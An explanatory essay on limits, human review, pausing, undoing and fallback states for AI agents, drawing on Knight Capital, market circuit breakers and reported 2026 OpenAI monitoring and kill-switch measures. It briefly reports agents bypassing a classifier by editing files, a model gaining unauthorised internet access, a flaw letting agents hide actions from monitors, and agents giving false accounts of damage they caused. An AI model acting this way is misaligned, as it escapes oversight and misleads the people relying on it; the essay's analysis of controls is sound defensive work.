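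These are policy statements that a later government could change. The agreement between the US and China included no means of verification and covered only the decision to use the weapons, while the American commitment also covers the information behind that decision. A president with a few minutes to respond to a machine's warning might have little real authority over the decision, despite having full formal authority.

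Singapore's guidance for finance leaves more to the institutions. *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a Business Times opinion piece by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, describes two documents from the Monetary Authority of Singapore, the country's central bank and financial regulator. Its guidelines on AI risk ask banks to match their controls to the risk and scale of their AI use. Its Safeguards for Agentic Finance at Runtime Framework gives more detailed guidance on how to authorise and record agents' actions and when to escalate them to a person.

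### Having a person present and making review effective

Requiring a person to be present is much easier than requiring that their review work. A bank can prove that someone was present with a signature on each transaction, but to prove that the review works, it would need evidence that the people signing would have caught a bad transaction. *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, quotes a warning that too many people treat human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying once someone is checking.

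The nuclear commitments mainly concern whether a human is present. Directive 3000.09 does more to make human judgement effective, since it also requires realistic testing, trained operators and controls that they can readily understand. Article 14 also goes beyond presence by requiring that people be able to oversee the system "effectively", but it sets no minimum share of errors they must catch and no maximum workload. It requires only that developers enable reviewers to remain aware of automation bias, and awareness does not necessarily remove the bias.

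A company can make part of this measurable, as Besanson does by requiring reviewers to answer before an action becomes hard to undo. Besanson's rule that sends orders above €50,000 to a manager is one way to implement Article 14, but the law does not set that figure. The company has to choose it, with advice from lawyers, and Besanson warns that a system can follow a rule perfectly even when the rule misreads the law.

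Pan similarly proposes that banks should be able to explain what risk each human checkpoint controls. Banks would need evidence of where people catch serious problems, where they change the agent's proposal, and where they only add delay. Pan accepts that a checkpoint may still be worth keeping for accountability even if people rarely intervene. For the purchasing company, the share of deliberately planted bad orders that its buyers catch would be better evidence of effective review than thousands of approvals in their names.

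### How narrow the limits should be

The best argument for narrow limits is that they work even when nobody knows what will go wrong. The $100,000 cap holds whether the agents misread a price list, share a faulty database or follow an attacker's instructions. The company doesn't have to estimate how often errors occur or how correlated they are, and it can test the cap by trying to exceed it. The cap also holds when reviewers are overloaded. Agents can still cause some kinds of harm within their limits, so the company also needs a way to stop them.

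Narrow limits also block useful actions. Suppose the hospitals need $150,000 of parts on five days a year, after supply disruptions, and a $100,000 cap blocks the last $50,000. If rescheduling operations costs the hospitals $5,000 on each of those days, the cap costs them $25,000 a year. Raising it to $150,000 would put another $50,000 at risk on the one working day in 1,000 when a shared fault makes the agents spend everything they can. That averages $50 per working day, or $12,500 a year, so on these figures the company should raise the cap. The answer would probably change if the extra spending could put dangerous parts into ventilators, which is another reason to set separate limits for life-support parts.

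Limits that send work to people are also expensive. Pan cites an estimate by the consultancy McKinsey that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service agent, compared with 20% to 25% for the AI model's computation. The estimate covers one use, and Pan notes that others will differ. If oversight costs that much, a rule that safely removes half the reviews saves a company much more than a cheaper model does.

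People and agents also find ways around limits that obstruct them. In the stress test by Ji and colleagues, the agent bypassed the classifier by editing files directly. Hospital staff who can't buy a valve through the purchasing system may phone a supplier and pay with a department's card, which none of the company's limits cover. Blycha and colleagues believe that most organisations already use AI agents that nobody approved, often without their directors' knowledge. A limit that is too tight may therefore increase the risk it was supposed to reduce, by moving the riskiest purchases to places where the company can't see them.

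An official exception can remove much of the reason for workarounds. The company could let two buyers jointly raise the cap to $200,000 for 24 hours, after which it would automatically return to $100,000. If they used the exception once a year, the ordinary cap would probably be about right, but weekly use would mean that the cap was too low or that the buyers had started approving increases without thinking.

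## Pausing, stopping and undoing

Some wrong decisions will get past every limit and reviewer. The harm they then do depends on the damage per unit of time (r), the time until someone or something detects the problem (d), and the time from detection until the damage stops (s). If damage builds up steadily, the total is:

harm = r × (d + s)

Suppose a fault in the parts database makes the purchasing agents get every high-stakes tradeoff wrong. They face 12.5 of these an hour. If each mistake costs $100,000, r is $1.25 million an hour. If the company takes three hours to notice the fault and another hour to stop the agents, it loses $5 million. Halving the detection time would save $1.875 million, three times as much as halving the stopping time. Running the agents at half speed would save $2.5 million, though it would also delay every correct order.

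The formula doesn't apply when one action does all the harm at once, as when an agent wipes a disk. A spending cap also changes the result, because it limits what the agents can spend however long the company takes to respond.

### Forty-five minutes at Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, a software fault at Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, cost the company more than $460 million. The US securities regulator's order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (SEC, 2013), traces the loss to a mistake during a software update a few days earlier. A technician installed new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent orders to the exchanges, and nobody checked the work.

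The eighth server still held an old trading function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. In 2005, Knight moved the counter that made this function stop once an order was filled. The new software reused a setting that had once switched the function on, so when trading opened, the old function started on the eighth server and kept sending orders after they were filled. While processing 212 customer orders, the server made over 4 million trades in 45 minutes. Knight was left with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold another $3.15 billion that it didn't own.

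Knight's $460 million loss from 45 minutes of trading averages about $10 million a minute. The loss from each minute varied, because it depended on the prices at which Knight later closed its positions, but stopping even ten minutes sooner would probably have saved a very large sum.

Senior employees at Knight noticed a large position building up as soon as the market opened. An internal system had already sent 97 emails about the error, starting at 8:01 a.m., but Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

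Staff therefore spent most of the 45 minutes looking for the cause and working out what to do, while the system kept trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which set off the old function on those servers too. Knight had no clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Disconnecting it would have stopped new trades before anyone knew the cause.

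A person could hardly have reacted fast enough to keep the loss small. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were building up, but no software enforced it. The positions grew by an average of $148 million a minute, so the account would have reached that limit in about a second.

### Pre-trade limits and circuit breakers

A pre-trade limit blocks an order before it reaches the exchange. The rule that Knight broke requires brokers to block orders that would exceed a preset credit or capital threshold, orders with an abnormal price or size, and orders that look like duplicates. Knight capped order prices at 9.5% from the best price on the market. The cap didn't protect against millions of orders at ordinary prices, and it didn't cover the 212 customer orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

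A circuit breaker stops everyone from trading, whoever caused the problem. The United States introduced market-wide breakers after the crash of October 1987 and price bands for individual stocks after a sudden crash in May 2010.

| | Trigger | What it stops | How trading resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-trade limit | An order would breach the broker's limit | That order | The broker corrects the order or changes the limit |
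| Price band for a large company's stock | The price reaches a limit 5% from its recent average and stays there for 15 seconds | Trading in that stock, usually for five minutes | Auction |
| Market-wide breaker, levels 1 and 2 | The S&P 500 share index falls 7% or 13% from the previous day's close | All US share trading for 15 minutes | Auctions |
| Market-wide breaker, level 3 | The index falls 20% | All US share trading for the rest of the day | The next trading day |

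The price bands are wider near the end of the day, and levels 1 and 2 don't halt trading after 3:25 p.m. In a reopening auction, the exchange collects orders during the halt and then finds the single price at which the most shares can trade, so being first no longer gives a trader much advantage.

The purchasing company could use the same idea in the rush for valves. Its hospitals together normally use 100 valves a day, so it might pause all valve orders once the daily total passes 300. The eighth order for 40 valves would trigger the pause. The rush would resume if the company just restarted the agents 15 minutes later. Instead, it could first collect all 50 requests, including the seven orders it could still cancel, and give each hospital 30 valves.

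Some evidence suggests that halts calm markets. During the crash of May 2010, futures on the S&P 500 fell more than 5% in under five minutes. The exchange then paused trading in them for five seconds, and prices steadied and began to recover. The market-wide breaker stopped trading on four days in March 2020, and the index did not go on to fall 13% on any of them. A working group of exchanges and trading firms concluded in 2021 that these halts had calmed the market. But the exchanges were judging their own rules, and nobody knows how prices would have moved without a halt.

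Halts can also make a sell-off worse. In 1994, the economist Avanidhar Subrahmanyam argued that traders who expect a halt may sell early to avoid being stuck with shares they want to sell. Economists call this the magnet effect. *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Hui Chen, Anton Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) reaches a similar result using a mathematical model of investors who disagree about what shares are worth. In the model, as a halt gets closer, the optimists cut their holdings because they won't be able to trade during it. This lowers prices and makes the halt more likely.

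China seemed to provide an example in January 2016, when it introduced a breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes after a 5% fall and closed the market after a 7% fall. The market reached the second threshold within ten minutes of reopening on 4 January, and in about two minutes on 7 January. The regulator then suspended the breaker after four days in force. Shares might have fallen sharply anyway, but the two thresholds were so close together that anyone who wanted to sell after the first halt had good reason to hurry.

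Halts probably work best when prices fall because of faulty orders or a brief shortage of buyers, since a pause gives people time to notice that prices are wrong. They help less when traders have lasting reasons to sell. If the purchasing agents knew the threshold, they might rush to order before a halt, unless the company made clear that early orders would get no priority.

### OpenAI's pause and 35-second halt

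On 20 September 2026, a model that OpenAI was training gained internet access that it wasn't supposed to have. A monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* quotes OpenAI as saying this caused confusion about whether the run should have been stopped. Staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours later, so most of the delay came after detection, as it did at Knight.

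OpenAI then paused training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The pause was to last until the company had confirmed that the gap was fixed and tested its defences further, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. Training resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). A stock exchange can restart after a fixed time because its halt is meant to let people think, but a software fault will still be there after 15 minutes, so it makes more sense to restart after a repair and a test.

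OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) presents pausing as one of several protections, which also include training without live internet access, monitoring, and safety reviews before a model moves to the next stage of development or use. With several layers, if one fails, another can limit the harm or give people a chance to intervene.

OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a new central system that stops a job's model output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. *Stopped in 35 secs* (Raj, 2026) reports that OpenAI is trying to reduce this delay to zero. If the central system fails, model output also stops.

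The 35 seconds begin only when the system receives an instruction to stop. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) describes a rule that OpenAI announced in August. Monitoring tools should alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity, and staff must pause the job if they can't show within another 30 minutes that the alarm is false. In the slowest case allowed, the model would stop an hour and 35 seconds after detection. Removing the 35 seconds would shorten the total by only 1%, so faster alerts and decisions would help much more.

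The August rule's best feature is probably that doubt leads to a pause, whereas Knight, unsure of the cause, left its system running. How disruptive OpenAI's approach is depends on how many alarms are false, and CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* notes that the company hasn't published that number. A fast halt also can't help if the monitor misses the problem. In a review earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times. OpenAI said it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, though the reviewers hadn't verified this.

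### Undoing the damage

Stopping an agent prevents further harm but doesn't reverse what it has already done. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, a study of 290 reports, gives some idea of how often people can repair damage to files. It examined the consequences in 207 reports where an agent had caused harm or someone had shown how to make it do so. Where the outcome was known, 31% of cases were easy to recover from, 29% took substantial effort and 40% were unrecoverable. That 40% is made up of 23% in which users lost everything affected and 17% in which they lost part of it.

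Users noticed the harm immediately in 83% of the cases where the time of detection was known. Quick detection often didn't help, because deleting a file takes only a moment. The agents were much worse at noticing. In 68% of cases, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong, and in another 11% it gave a false account of what had happened. These percentages come from public reports, and people are more likely to report a wiped drive than a file they restored in ten seconds. They also can't report harm they never noticed, so the 83% is probably too high.

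A snapshot is a saved copy of a system at one moment. Restoring it removes any good work done since, along with the bad, and can't restore anything outside the system. If the purchasing company restored yesterday's order database, its suppliers would still have today's orders. The agents would have no record of those orders and might place them again.

Staging keeps an agent's changes separate until someone accepts them. YoloFS, a file system, stages changes and takes snapshots between steps. On 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects, agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the task, but it remained staged, so the user could still reject it. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time with or without YoloFS, but needed less input from users with it. This is promising, but 11 tasks is a small test, and a tired user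 might accept all the staged changes without reading them.

Delayed execution puts a fixed wait between a decision and its effect, as when an email program holds each message for 30 seconds. The purchasing company's reversal window works in the same way. If the window lasts w hours, and the company cancels every order it still can as soon as it stops the agents, the lasting harm is:

harm = r × (d + s − w), or zero if w is longer than d + s

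In the database example, the company took four hours to detect the fault and stop the agents. With a cancellation window of eight working hours, it could cancel all 50 bad orders. If the company took 12 working hours to stop the agents, they would make 150 bad orders, and it could cancel only the latest 100. The other 50 would already have shipped, at a cost of $5 million. The window helps more than a faster halt would, although hospitals would still need replacements for the cancelled orders.

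Once the window has closed, the company may still be able to compensate for an action by returning a part or paying for another. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed breaking a long database job into steps and giving each step a second action that offsets it. If a later step fails, the system runs the offsetting actions for the completed steps in reverse order. An agent that had booked a courier and then ordered a valve would cancel the valve first and then the courier. An offsetting action doesn't always restore the original state. For example, the courier may charge a cancellation fee.

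Some actions can't be undone. In the file study, 17% of cases involved leaked secrets. The owner of a leaked password can replace it but can't take back information a thief has already used it to get. Similarly, returning a faulty valve doesn't reverse the harm it did to a patient. Review before the action is most valuable in such cases, because stopping or undoing comes too late.

### When halting is dangerous

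Engineers distinguish between fail-safe systems, which become safe when they stop, and fail-operational systems, which have to keep working after a fault. Many systems are somewhere in between.

| System | Effect of a complete halt | Typical fallback state |
|---|---|---|
| AI training run | Results arrive late | No model output |
| Train | Passengers wait | Brakes on |
| Nuclear reactor | Fuel keeps producing heat | Chain reaction off, cooling on |
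| Aircraft in flight | It crashes | Pilots or backup systems keep flying and land |
| Power grid | Hospitals, water pumps and homes lose power | Some customers disconnected to protect the rest |

A nuclear reactor still produces about 6% of its full heat just after it shuts down. The reactors running at Fukushima in Japan shut down automatically when an earthquake struck in March 2011. A tsunami then knocked out power to the cooling systems, and three reactors melted down.

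Handing control to a person isn't always safe either. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors on an Air France flight over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots suddenly had to fly by hand and lost control within minutes. All 228 people on board died. Leaving the autopilot on could have been dangerous too, because it no longer had reliable speed readings.

Shutting down one part of a power grid can overload another. During the North American blackout of August 2003, power lines disconnected automatically to avoid damage, which pushed their load onto other lines. A US-Canadian investigation concluded that cutting off 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron early enough could have prevented the wider collapse. Instead, the grid lost about 61,800 megawatts, and some 50 million people lost power. But whoever ordered the smaller cut would have had to leave many customers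 without power, without being certain that it was necessary.

The right fallback state can also change with circumstances. A parked car is usually safe, but Waymo's stalled cars blocked firefighters during the San Francisco blackout.

The purchasing company can compare the cost of halting with the harm it would prevent. Suppose suppliers shipped every order immediately, so the company could not cancel any, and checking an alarm about the parts database took an hour. Continuing for that hour would cost $1.25 million if the alarm were real. Halting would delay 1,250 orders at a cost of, say, $20 each, or $25,000 in total, so it would be worthwhile if the chance of a real fault were above 2%.

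If the halt also had a 1% chance of causing a death, and the company valued preventing a death at $10 million, the halt would cost another $100,000 on average and the threshold would rise to 10%. The company could avoid most of that extra cost by sending urgent life-support orders to its buyers and halting the rest. With the usual reversal window, it could often let the agents continue during the check and cancel their orders if the alarm proved real.

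Developers also have commercial reasons not to stop. OpenAI said its September pause hurt it competitively, according to Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?*. In November, Anthropic said it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks, though no security incident had prompted the delay. OpenAI has called for common industry standards so that companies that spend longer on safety don't fall behind.

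### Choosing and testing a fallback state

Before choosing a fallback state, the purchasing company has to work out what stops when the agents stop, and how long hospitals can manage without it. The fallback must also work without whatever has failed. If the agents and the emergency ordering program rely on the same rented model, an outage of that model will stop both.

The three reviewers could take over the high-stakes tradeoffs, but not all 1,250 decisions that the agents make each hour. It would be reasonable to stop ordering gloves and paper, have a simple program reorder approved life-support parts in last week's quantities, and refer shortages to the buyers. The program might order too much of some parts, but it wouldn't need a language model. If the fault were in the list of approved parts, the program would have to stop too.

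The company then needs to test this by switching the agents off. Netflix popularised a version of this with Chaos Monkey, a program that deliberately shut down some of its servers during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. If the company ran one drill a week for a year and all 52 succeeded, the failure rate could still be nearly 6% by the rule of three. The drills would also have to include days of heavy demand, because a fallback that works for one hospital may fail when 50 need it at once.

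A test can cause an accident if nobody checks that systems have returned to normal afterwards. In October 2011, ten months before its much larger loss, Knight ran a weekend test of its disaster recovery. One trading desk was still using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and the company lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight added a check of the test data to its procedures, but the SEC criticised the company for preventing only a repeat of that exact problem instead of asking whether other systems could also send faulty orders.

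Restarting also creates a risk. After a day's halt, the purchasing fleet would have 10,000 decisions waiting, some of them based on stock levels that had since changed. If all 50 agents restarted together, they could cause another rush for scarce parts. The company could require every agent to check current stock before ordering, and could restart five agents and watch their orders for an hour before restarting the other 45.
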